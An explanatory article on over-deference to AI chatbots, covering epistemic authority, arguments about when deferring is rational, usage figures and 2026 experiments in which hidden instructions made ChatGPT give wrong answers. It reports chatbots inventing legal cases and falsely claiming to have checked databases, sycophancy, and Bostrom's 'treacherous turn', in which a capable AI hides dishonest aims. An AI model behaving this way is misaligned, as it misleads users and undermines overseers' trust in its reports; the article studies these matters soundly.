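# Over-deference to AI chatbots: trust, independent judgement and power over belief

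## What it means to defer to a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Similar programs include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and xAI's Grok. People use chatbots to write, code and make pictures, and also to find out what is true and what they should do. Some users accept the answers without checking them. Over-deference means believing such answers more readily than they deserve.

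A worker at the American car-parts chain AutoZone, who posts on TikTok as Mya, said she told a customer that the shop did not carry a certain product. He left, then came back a few minutes later to inform her that "AI told him we DO stock it". The story rests on Mya's word alone, since neither she nor AutoZone had answered Motor1's questions when the site published *AutoZone Worker Claims Product Is Sold Out*. Other people described similar encounters. One commenter recalled a customer who wanted an out-of-print book, cited an AI overview that listed it as in stock, and said the overview was "a lot smarter than you and I".

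### Deference, authority and over-deference

Epistemic deference is believing something because a source says so, while setting aside one's own reasons or giving them less weight. Mya's customer deferred to the chatbot when he gave its answer more weight than what Mya, who worked among the shelves, had just told him. Had he believed Mya, he would have been deferring to her. Deference is normal and nothing to be ashamed of. Patients defer to doctors and clients to lawyers, usually without being able to follow the reasoning.

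A source is worth deferring to if it has epistemic authority, meaning it is in a much better position than the person deferring to know the truth in some domain. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) borrows a fuller definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, in which a source is an authority for a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time and for a particular goal, such as forming true beliefs. The source must be in a substantially better position than the person and be able and prepared to help, and the person must correctly believe this. Authority is therefore relative to whoever is asking. Expertise is harder to attain, because an expert has to know more than most of the community. Mya can be an authority for a customer on what her shop sells without being an expert on engines. Antonio, another AutoZone worker, told Motor1 that he is "definitely not an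 expert" (*Man Asks Autozone Worker A Question. The Worker Recommends Lucas*). His customer checked his advice about a fuel additive against ChatGPT, and a second opinion on that question seems sensible.

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can be an authority. Lange thinks that some AI systems qualify, because what counts is reliability and a superior position. A theory of authority based only on performance would support this view. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, denies that chatbots qualify, because they produce text with no concern for whether it is true. Theories that require an authority to hold beliefs would support Magnus's conclusion.

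Over-deference is deferring to a source more than its reliability on the question at hand warrants. A chatbot may be excellent at explaining what a torque wrench does but useless for finding out whether a particular branch has any left. A person can over-defer even when the answer is right. We can't tell from Mya's account whether AutoZone stocked the product. If the chatbot made a plausible guess that happened to be right, the customer over-deferred and was lucky. If it drew on AutoZone's own product page, he had a fair reason to walk back in, and Mya may have been mistaken. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock. He knows the site can be wrong, but it is good enough for ordinary purposes.

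People can also defer too little. Lange warns against irrational scepticism, where someone rejects a better judgement in favour of a worse one. Even where deference is right, there is a dispute over whether the authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons (preemption) or be added to them as one strong reason among others (the total evidence view).

### Treating a source as infallible

In the most extreme form of over-deference, a person treats the source as unable to err. Suppose the customer, having read the chatbot's answer, is 90 per cent sure that the shop stocks the product, which is odds of nine to one. Mya then says that it does not, and such a denial is ten times as likely if the shop does not stock the product as if it does. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides his odds by ten. They fall to nine to ten, a little under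 50 per cent, so he ought to ask her to check the system. If he had started at 99.9 per cent, he would still be about 99 per cent sure. If he had started at 100 per cent, neither her denial nor any further evidence, such as empty shelves, would lower his confidence.

Treating a source as infallible means trusting it so completely that no contrary evidence could lower that trust. If someone is certain that a chatbot is right and a clerk disagrees with it, they will conclude that the clerk is lazy or ignorant. Each disagreement then lowers their trust in the clerk but not in the chatbot.

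Slashdot's *Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, which summarises reporting by 404 Media, describes a Library Freedom Project survey that found patrons increasingly trust chatbots over librarians and become defensive when told that the titles a chatbot recommended are fictional. Librarians are also at a disadvantage in these arguments. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that ChatGPT generates an estimated 15 per cent of the reference questions her library receives by email, and that some of these cite works or documents that do not exist. She said it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record does not exist.

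Lange suggests why users might treat AI systems in particular this way. The systems' reasoning is hidden and their record in many fields is good, so a user may assume that the system has already taken the user's own reasons into account. Human experts hesitate, contradict themselves or get flustered, which makes their fallibility easier to notice. This is a philosophical argument rather than an empirical finding, but it fits what the librarians describe.

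Few users would call a chatbot infallible, but some argue as if it were. In *There is no oracle*, Henderson describes online debates in which one side reports what "the AI says" and expects that to end the dispute, and users of the social network X who ask Grok whether an opponent's claim is true. He also recalls a CNN commentator who posted ChatGPT's list of presidents who had pardoned relatives. ChatGPT had invented the list, and when people challenged her, she told them to take it up with ChatGPT. Henderson contrasts these cases with Socrates, who heard that the oracle at Delphi had named him the wisest of men and set out to find somebody wiser. In Plato's account, Socrates assumes that the god does not lie but tests the claim anyway, which suggests that people can check a source even when they are very confident in it.

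### Trust, reliance, offloading and automation bias

Several neighbouring terms are easy to run together with deference.

Magnus takes up the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of one kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude, or "a disposition against deliberating", which people can have towards objects as well as persons. Trust between people usually also requires that the other person be competent and sincere. A speaker must have beliefs to be sincere or insincere, and Magnus argues that chatbots have none in the usual sense. He concludes that this richer kind of trust makes no sense for chatbots and that unquestioning trust in them is unwise.

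Reliance is the act of using an output. A warehouse worker whose employer makes him follow a stock program relies on it, whatever he thinks of it. Someone who trusts a chatbot completely but never uses it does not rely on it. Deference concerns what a person comes to believe and whose reasons they accept for believing it. The difference matters for evidence because an experimenter can watch people rely on an answer but has to infer that they believed it.

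Cognitive offloading means handing a defined task to a tool, such as a calculator or a shopping list, while keeping charge of the overall judgement. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that people have always done this, and that writing and calculating devices often reorganised human thinking without weakening it. They think that users who treat a chatbot as an oracle also hand over the weighing of evidence. In their view, because an explanation always comes with the answer, these users keep an illusion of understanding after they have lost the ability to check the answer. The paper argues a position and reports no experiment, and its authors concede that nobody has directly validated the framework.

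Automation bias is an older finding about people who work with automated systems. Gutoreva and colleagues summarise it as a tendency to over-accept a system's confident recommendations and check them less, especially when short of time or preoccupied. The term describes an error, whereas deference can be reasonable. Cognitive surrender, a newer term from Shaw and Nave, means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

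### How an answer comes about

How much deference a chatbot deserves depends partly on where its answers come from. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts which word is likely to come next in a string of text. Developers train the model on large amounts of text, including much of the internet and other sources that the companies do not disclose. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions resemble that text. To answer a question, the model predicts a word, adds it to the string, and repeats these steps to build sentences and paragraphs.

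Scholars disagree about whether this gives a model any picture of the world. Magnus holds that a chatbot has only a map of discourse, with no independent connection to what the discourse is about. He also reports an experiment that gives some support to the opposite view. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on written records of the board game Othello and found compelling evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a general chatbot mixes whatever it has learned about the game with discussion of the game's history and essays on Shakespeare's play.

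Bulk training alone produces a program that continues text, not a helpful assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and what it favours, and much of it uses human judgements about good and bad outputs. Magnus notes that OpenAI hired workers in Kenya through a subcontractor to tag offensive and toxic passages, so that the model's output would be more proper. Somebody has to decide what counts as offensive, or as a balanced answer to a political question, and those decisions affect the model's weights.

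The company that runs the chatbot then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user usually does not see. The company can use it to set a tone, rule out a topic or tell the model to recommend the company's own products. It can rewrite the prompt in minutes, without retraining the model.

For some questions, the program also searches the web and gives the model what it finds along with the question. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, an interview with the ChatGPT product lead Adam Fry, reports that ChatGPT does this for finance and health questions, among others, where users want current facts. The model also receives the earlier conversation, which can change its answer. When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about an obscure thesis in the philosophy of science, it replied that it had no information. When he first asked about a better-known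 argument and then asked how the thesis related to it, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs, often terrible ones.

People who learn to talk like physicists generally learn some physics too, so readers reasonably take fluency in a subject as a sign of knowledge. Magnus argues that chatbots break this link, because training on expert prose teaches them the style whether or not a given claim is true. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked the legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. Chatbots that can search have an advantage over those Magnus was writing about, which date from 2023 and early 2024. But users still cannot tell from the style whether a source supports a claim, because a confident paragraph reads much the same either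 way.

### One answer in place of a list

A conventional search engine returns a list of results, so somebody looking for a car part might see the manufacturer's page, a shop's listing, a reseller and a forum where mechanics disagree. Gutoreva and colleagues observe that this layout shows competing sources and where each claim comes from by default, which nudges the user to compare them. A chatbot searches, weighs and summarises in a single step and returns one fluent answer. This saves effort, but it also hides which sources the system used, how it weighed them and what it left out.

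The contrast between search engines and chatbots is easy to exaggerate. A ranked list is already a selection, and Gutoreva and colleagues admit that the older arrangement was imperfect. Many chatbot answers now come with links, and search engines now put AI summaries above their lists, like the one read by the customer with the out-of-print book. But by default, someone using a list still has to do some comparing before he has an answer, while someone using a chatbot gets the answer first and must decide to look for disagreement. Magnus expects that chatbot users often won't, and notes that most people long ago stopped checking websites against older media.

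### How many people ask

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay, according to a December Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed over a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025, though monthly and weekly counts are not comparable, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out.

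Fry also told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT handles about one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* cautions that the figure is OpenAI's own and that the company did not give the source of its Google total or the period or region covered. A mid-2025 estimate by the search-data firm Ahrefs was about 12 per cent.

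The best breakdown of what people want from ChatGPT is a working paper on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the paper's main result is that 49 per cent of messages were "asking" and 40 per cent were "doing", or requests for the program to produce something. OpenAI (2026) defines asking as seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. ChatGPT received some 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so roughly 1.2 billion a day were requests for information or advice. The share of messages on the topic "seeking information" rose from 14 to 24 per cent in a year, according to Search Engine Journal, which adds that the study had not been peer reviewed and covered only consumer accounts. Newer data in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026)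 show people increasingly using ChatGPT at work to get tasks done, while asking remains the largest category outside work.

These figures show how often people have the opportunity to defer to a chatbot, and how few companies supply the answers. They don't show how many of the answers people believed or checked, and someone who asks for a recipe or an explanation of long division is hardly surrendering their judgement. Many people are also uneasy about AI despite its wide use. Half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that its growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

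This deference raises a worry about power. Many people defer to chatbots on questions of fact and of what to do. Most of them use the same few systems and check little of what they read there. Someone at a company that trains or runs one of these systems decides what its answers will be like, and so may gain power over what all those people believe.

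## When deferring to an AI is reasonable

Deferring to a machine can be reasonable. If a source answers a certain kind of question correctly more often than a person does, following it will usually leave that person with more true beliefs than working things out alone. Philosophers debated the limits of this reasoning long before chatbots existed, mostly in relation to doctors and financial advisers, and much of that debate also applies to chatbots.

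### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about political authority, imagined a man deciding whether to sell some shares. An expert advises him, and all he knows about her is that she is more likely to make the right decision than he is. Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from decisions to beliefs in a book of 2012, and Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, takes her version apart in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

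1. A person wants to believe what is true and avoid believing what is false.
2. On questions of this kind, the source is more likely to be right than he is when he works out the answer himself.
3. If he lets his own judgement overrule the source some of the time, then on those occasions he falls back to his own, higher rate of error.
4. So he can match the source's record only by letting its verdict take the place of his own judgement altogether.

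The conclusion is preemption, where the authority's belief is a reason that, in Zagzebski's words, "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". She asks people to stop counting those other reasons, not to forget them. But an authority can lose its position because of what it says. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, borrows her case of a trusted doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, at which point the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. In his view, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time is also not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time, because the lead is too small.

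### A case where deferring wins

Suppose a user answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 90 per cent correctly, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 63, both are wrong on 3, only the AI is right on 27, and only the user is right on 7. They therefore disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those, or about 79 per cent.

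A user who always sides with the AI scores 90. If he sides with it in only three-quarters of their disagreements, chosen at random, he scores 85. The assumption of independence has a limited effect. Because the AI's total is 20 points higher than the user's, the questions that only the AI gets right must outnumber those that only the user gets right by 20, however their errors overlap. Of the questions that only one of them gets right, the AI therefore gets between 75 and 100 per cent.

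This arithmetic shows which answer the user should pick, but not that he should discard his own reasons. On the total evidence view, he weighs them alongside the AI's verdict, and in this example he ends up with the same answers as if he had deferred. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, the AI's verdict gives odds of nine to one and his own judgement gives odds of seven to three. When the two conflict, the odds favour the AI by 27 to 7, which is the same 79 per cent. When they agree, the odds multiply to 21 to 1, or about 95 per cent. Someone who has discarded his own reasons will be 90 per cent sure in both cases, which is too sure after a disagreement and not sure enough after an agreement. Jäger reports a general form of this point from the philosopher Katherine Dormandy, who argues that an authority's belief together with an independent good reason supports a claim better than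 the authority's belief alone. Raz's argument therefore applies to a user who compromises at random, but not to one who weighs the evidence properly.

Keren also objects that beliefs differ from share sales. The man must either sell or not sell, but someone who wonders whether a claim is true can also suspend judgement. If the user in the example suspends judgement whenever he and the AI disagree, he holds a belief on 66 questions and is wrong on only 3 of them. If he always deferred, he would be wrong on 10, but he would also hold 27 more true beliefs. Suspending judgement is therefore better only if a false belief is at least about four times as bad as a true one is good (27 divided by 7), which may be the case for drug interactions but surely isn't for a pub quiz. When he has to act one way or the other, Raz's argument applies again.

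A chatbot can also be more reliable than its user and still be too unreliable to defer to. Keren describes ignorant Al, who is very likely to get a question wrong, and sophomore Sue, who is slightly less likely to. Sue may be the best source Al has, but if someone asks him how he knows, he can't just reply that his other methods were worse. Keren therefore requires Al to have grounds for thinking that his source has good reasons for what it says. In his view, an authority can pass on good reasons but can't create them by speaking. When a chatbot recommends a book that doesn't exist, there are no good reasons to pass on.

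### A case where blanket deference loses

Lange constructs the AI version of the argument to reject it. Under what he calls AI preemptionism, users replace their own reasons with the output of any AI system that they rightly recognise as an authority in the domain. The idea is attractive because some systems outperform human experts at narrow tasks, they don't get tired, and developers can improve them faster than a person builds up expertise. Lange adds that they operate without social or economic pressures, but this is harder to accept for a commercial chatbot because the company behind it faces both.

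The weak point is the phrase "questions of this kind" in the second step. An overall score can hide two very different kinds of question. Suppose the figures look like this:

| Kind of question | Share of all questions | AI correct | User correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is strong | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| AI is weak | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The AI might be strong on questions about how car parts work and weak on questions about what the local branch has in stock. A user who ignores the AI gets 68 per cent of the questions right, and one who always defers to it gets 86 per cent. A user who defers only where the AI is strong, and trusts himself elsewhere, gets 92 per cent.

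The last six points depend on whether he can tell the two kinds of question apart. Misplacing a question of either kind lowers his accuracy on it by 30 percentage points. But strong questions are four times as common, so he has four times as many chances to doubt the AI needlessly. Sorting therefore helps only if he catches weak questions at more than four times the rate at which he wrongly suspects strong ones. If he catches half of the weak questions and wrongly suspects a tenth of the strong ones, he scores 86.6 per cent, barely more than without sorting. If he places four in five questions correctly within each group, he scores 86, the same as without sorting. If he sorts by tossing a coin, he scores 77.

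The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions for a given person and a given chatbot. Still, they count against two common pieces of advice. "Trust the better source" scores six points below what is achievable, and "be sceptical of AI", followed indiscriminately, does worse than trusting it.

### Why the usual checks fail

Magnus examines how a reader might decide which of a chatbot's claims to believe. He argues that five checks people commonly use on unfamiliar online sources all work badly for chatbots. Two of these checks are the source's reputation and whether the writing sounds like an expert's. He thinks neither helps a reader much in judging a program that imitates expert prose without any concern for truth.

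A reader can also ask whether a claim is plausible in itself, though Magnus accepts this check only as a reason to doubt an answer. When he asked ChatGPT about the obscure James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it once told him that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the name that this is wrong, and may then discount the rest of the answer. People usually signal whether they are reporting a fact or guessing, but Magnus thinks that a chatbot makes no such distinction, so the plausibility of its answer is little reason to trust it.

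Another method is calibration, which means testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it a little beyond that. This works with a human expert because her knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where one's own does. It would have misled Magnus, because ChatGPT could give him good answers on the better-known argument and wrong ones on the thesis. In the mixed case above, a user who tests the AI on questions it answers well learns nothing about the questions it answers badly.

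The remaining check is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking a second chatbot, or the same one twice, adds little, and asks, if a person is going to consult traditional sources anyway, "why consult the chatbot at all?" One reason is that many chatbots now supply links, so a user might consult one to find the sources. The old checks work again if he opens a link and judges its publisher or author, but they don't help if he reads only the chatbot's summary.

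### Signs that an answer has gone wrong

Lange argues that three long-standing objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI.

One is that it encourages uncritical deference. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot worked out that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him 5,500 feet was enough, changed the route, and gave no explanation. Bocheński eventually complied, without knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Chatbot users often don't know whether the chatbot has considered their reasons either, and Lange expects them to give it the benefit of the doubt more readily than they would a person.

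Entrenchment is the danger that a person with bad authorities can never get rid of them. In Jennifer Lackey's example, terrorists or white supremacists have shaped a person's thinking. He will choose his authorities accordingly, and preemption then leaves him no reasons of his own with which to correct them. Jäger points out that such leaders don't count as authorities if the definition requires them to actually be better informed, but the follower can't tell that they aren't. Lange thinks that AI could make entrenchment harder to notice, because algorithms can also select what a user reads elsewhere. This objection depends on the system already being corrupt and the user having few other sources, so it applies to some users much more than to others.

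The last objection is that people who defer lose their own grounds for what they believe. Lange imagines a doctor who sets aside her medical reasoning in favour of a diagnosis that an AI system gives without explanation. Even if the diagnosis is right, she no longer understands why. Jäger notes that good teachers want their pupils to see where their own reasons fail and where they hold up, not to set those reasons aside.

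Much of this rests on Lange's claim that AI systems lack clear signs of failure, since they show no "hesitation, self-doubt, or accessible reasoning processes". That may be true of a program that labels a scan without explanation, but it is out of date for current chatbots. Many show working before they answer, they often say they are unsure, and they sometimes decline to answer. They also contradict themselves, which anyone can notice.

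These warning signs help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In the mixed case, a warning would have to appear over four times as often on weak questions as on strong ones before obeying it worked better than always deferring. A standard caution under every medical answer doesn't help, because it appears on right and wrong answers alike. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, mentions research which found that models had become more likely to answer questions they get wrong, so refusals, perhaps the clearest warning, had become rarer where they were needed. That finding is more than a year old and may not hold for newer models. Magnus goes further and holds that how confident a chatbot sounds has nothing to do with the claim it is making. Researchers can test this by counting how often hedged answers turn out to be wrong.

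A reader can inspect the reasoning a chatbot displays and may catch a slip in arithmetic or a false assumption about his situation. But he has to know enough to recognise the mistake, and the displayed steps are also generated text, which may not show how the model arrived at its answer. So Lange is wrong that the signs are missing, but he has a point that a lay user can't take them at face value.

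### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

In place of preemption, Lange proposes a version of the total evidence view. The user defers by default to a recognised AI authority, but withholds or reconsiders his deference if any of the following holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
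- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Despite its name, this view is close to preemption with exceptions. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and his own reasons seem to have no effect on what he believes. Some defenders of preemption now allow exceptions too. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrowed version on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. In practice, the two camps disagree mostly about how long the list of exceptions should be.

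A layperson would struggle to apply the domain criterion on Lange's list to a general chatbot. A hospital can find out which kinds of scan its imaging software has passed trials on. A general chatbot answers questions on almost anything and has no similarly defined domain, so the user still has to guess which questions it answers poorly.

Recurring errors are no easier to detect, because one person sees few answers and discovers few of the mistakes in them. Public reports help a little, but Magnus warns that we can't use a figure for one chatbot to judge another, and that a company may change its model between conversations. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious answer, the model may have improved in general, or engineers may have patched only that answer.

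Disagreement between authorities is much more usable, because people can notice that a pharmacist or the manufacturer's manual contradicts a language model without understanding how the model works. But checking takes time the user was hoping to save, and he still has to judge whether the other source is comparably reliable. Jäger cites Thomas Grundmann's suggestion that laypeople can also look for logical mistakes and conflicts with established findings in other disciplines.

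A layperson often has many reasons that the system didn't consider. He knows his own symptoms, and he can see the shelf. Lange suggests that he give the new information to the AI and ask for an updated assessment. That is sensible if his question left something out. It works less well if the model is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, since the model may then change its answer just because he objected.

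Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities. He requires at least sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of his conditions applies. Medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical trials come close. Most chatbot conversations fall well short, so his default of deferring does not apply to them. That standard seems too strict for a question about how long to boil an egg, but it is reasonable for one about dosage, where a mistake would be worse than the inconvenience of a phone call to check.

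### Can a chatbot be an authority at all?

Rico Hauswald has tried to settle whether AI systems are epistemic authorities by redefining the term. The usual definition requires a speaker who knows more than the listener and passes that knowledge on by testimony, and chatbots probably lack the beliefs and intentions this requires. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, reports that Hauswald noticed people already defer to things that lack these features. He therefore proposed that an authority is anything that supplies indicators of truth strong enough that a person should believe what they indicate, which would include a sufficiently reliable chatbot.

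Bell objects that Hauswald's account would also make a tree an authority on its own age, since its rings reliably indicate it, and nobody wants to describe a tree that way. If he is right, Hauswald has reduced authority to reliability. Zagzebski had already allowed that an authority could be an object or even a strategy, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

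Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), argue that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, so high accuracy alone doesn't oblige people to rely on them. Mizrahi, in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), argues that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. Accountability does give people a reason to expect care from a doctor, who may lose her licence. But people reasonably believe thermometer readings even though thermometers can't be held accountable, so accountability can't be a requirement for justified belief in general.

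Bell prefers to set the definitions aside and reason about an AI as if it were a human witness, unless a difference between the two bears on the question. When two chatbots disagree, for instance, a user can ask what record each one has, what biases each might have, and where most authorities stand, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman recommends for rival experts. But the differences often matter. Agreement among ten chatbots that learned from much the same text is weaker evidence than agreement among ten doctors who examined the patient separately. Whatever the label, the user in the mixed case still needs to know where the system is reliable.

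### Deferring to a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered machines that far exceed human abilities in almost every field. He proposed a principle of epistemic deference. In the EA Forum's summary, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. This is the track-record argument applied to the widest possible gap in ability. The user would do better than the machine on few or no questions, so he would hardly need to work out when to defer.

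However, the principle compares beliefs, and people would have access only to what the machine told them. Bostrom's conclusion follows only if they already know that the machine is honest. A dishonest machine could know the right answer and give another, and its superior knowledge would make things worse because it could predict which falsehoods people would fail to detect. It could also choose which questions to answer wrongly, whereas in the mixed case the AI's errors fall on certain questions by accident.

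A long record of correct answers might not show that an AI is honest. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour serves its aims, and stops once it is strong enough. If an honest system and a deceptive one would both have given the same thousand correct answers, those answers are no evidence of which one people are using.

Danaher, a legal scholar, compares the treacherous turn to sceptical theism, the view that humans can't judge whether God has good reasons for permitting apparent evils. He argues that both moves severely undermine what their defenders can claim to know. He was criticising the case for expecting disaster from AI, but the same difficulty applies to Bostrom's principle. If good behaviour can't establish that a system is honest, its track record can't justify deference, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere,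 such as examining the system's internal workings. Bostrom could reply that "whenever feasible" covers only systems whose honesty people have already established. That would rescue the principle but leave open how to establish honesty, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, offer a weaker rule, epistemic heed, under which people should use their own reason as far as they can while heeding the superintelligence's output whenever possible. They mainly want to protect practical wisdom, but the rule also preserves the reasons people would need to catch a false answer. It would help only with falsehoods that human reason can detect.

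## Why people accept AI answers, right or wrong

Someone who wants to defer to an AI only where it is reliable has to notice when it is wrong. In several experiments from 2026, researchers controlled which of the AI's answers were right and found that people mostly didn't notice the wrong ones.

### An AI that is secretly wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some work. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, because if it cost ten, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

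In Study 1, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, which appeared beside each problem. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer on some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way. Participants typed in their own final answers and could reject its advice.

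People who had the AI opened the chat on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they gave the AI's answer on 92.7 per cent of the problems where it was right and 79.8 per cent of those where it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the problems, while those with the AI solved 71.0 per cent when its advice was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty.

Access to the AI also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for those without it, although about half of the AI's advice was wrong. People who happened to get more faulty advice were not significantly less confident.

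Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, outside the brain, whose answers can replace both. The results don't depend on this three-system theory, and a reader could accept them while still thinking of the AI as just another adviser.

### How much harm the wrong advice did

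The 79.8 per cent figure counts only the problems on which people opened the chat. They opened it on 52.8 per cent of the problems where it was faulty, so they consulted it and then gave its wrong answer on about 42 per cent of all the faulty-chat problems. They also chose when to ask, and presumably asked more often when they were stuck and had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

The AI's faulty answer was also the mistake that people tend to make unaided. People working alone got 54 per cent of the problems wrong, and many of them probably gave the same tempting answer. If someone already thinks the ball costs ten cents, asks the AI and gets the same answer, Shaw and Nave's measure counts him as following its advice, even though the advice didn't change his answer.

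The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Access to the AI and the errors in its advice were assigned at random, so this fall of about 14 points excludes the mistakes people would have made anyway. However, it is an average that includes problems on which people did not open the chat. If an unopened chat made no difference, the whole fall came from the problems on which they opened it. Faulty advice then lowered accuracy on those problems by about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528), which is a serious loss but much smaller than 80.

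People also had some reason to consult the AI. Although right and wrong advice were about equally common, people who had the AI solved about 51 per cent of the problems overall, five percentage points more than people who didn't. Nobody had told those with the AI that the researchers had tampered with it.

Shaw and Nave define surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but they also did not measure how much thought people gave to an answer before adopting it. Across their three studies combined, they counted every wrong answer that someone took from the AI as surrender, which came to 73.2 per cent of the problems on which people consulted the AI and it was wrong. That figure includes anyone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing, as well as anyone who just copied the answer. The experiments therefore show that people adopted wrong answers, but not that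 they did so with minimal scrutiny.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. They opened the chat slightly less often than those without the limit (49.9 against 53.9 per cent of problems) and followed faulty advice about equally often (72.3 against 74.6 per cent of the time). Shaw and Nave had expected the time limit to increase reliance on the AI, but it mainly made people worse at the problems. On the one problem that each participant had to solve without the AI, accuracy was 32.6 per cent with the limit and 46.9 per cent without it.

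Accurate AI advice made up for much of this. Among people who used the chat at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3 per cent of the problems when the advice was right and only 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Those without time pressure solved 80.0 and 20.4 per cent. These people chose to use the chat, so some of the difference between their results and everyone else's may come from the kind of people they were.

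In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed accurate advice slightly more often (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

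| Share of problems solved | No AI | Accurate AI | Faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

But the incentives helped people even more when they had no AI to consult. Compared with working alone, faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 points in the group with incentives. An AI that was wrong half the time raised the control group's accuracy by about seven points but left the incentive group's accuracy unchanged. The comparison is rough because each participant answered only one problem without the AI. Shaw and Nave also gave the money and the feedback together, so their study can't show which of the two helped. People outside a laboratory rarely learn within seconds whether a chatbot was right.

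### Giving up "I don't know"

One objection to such experiments is that following an AI is usually rational, so the habit may serve people well even though researchers can design situations where it fails. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to rule out this explanation by choosing questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

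Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could decline to answer any question. Few people write about such details online, so a model trained on text tends to invent an answer. The experiments used Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong.

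In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers, and the gap widened to 44 against 3 per cent. Answering more often would have been a benefit if the advice had been good, but bad advice gave people no better grounds for answering.

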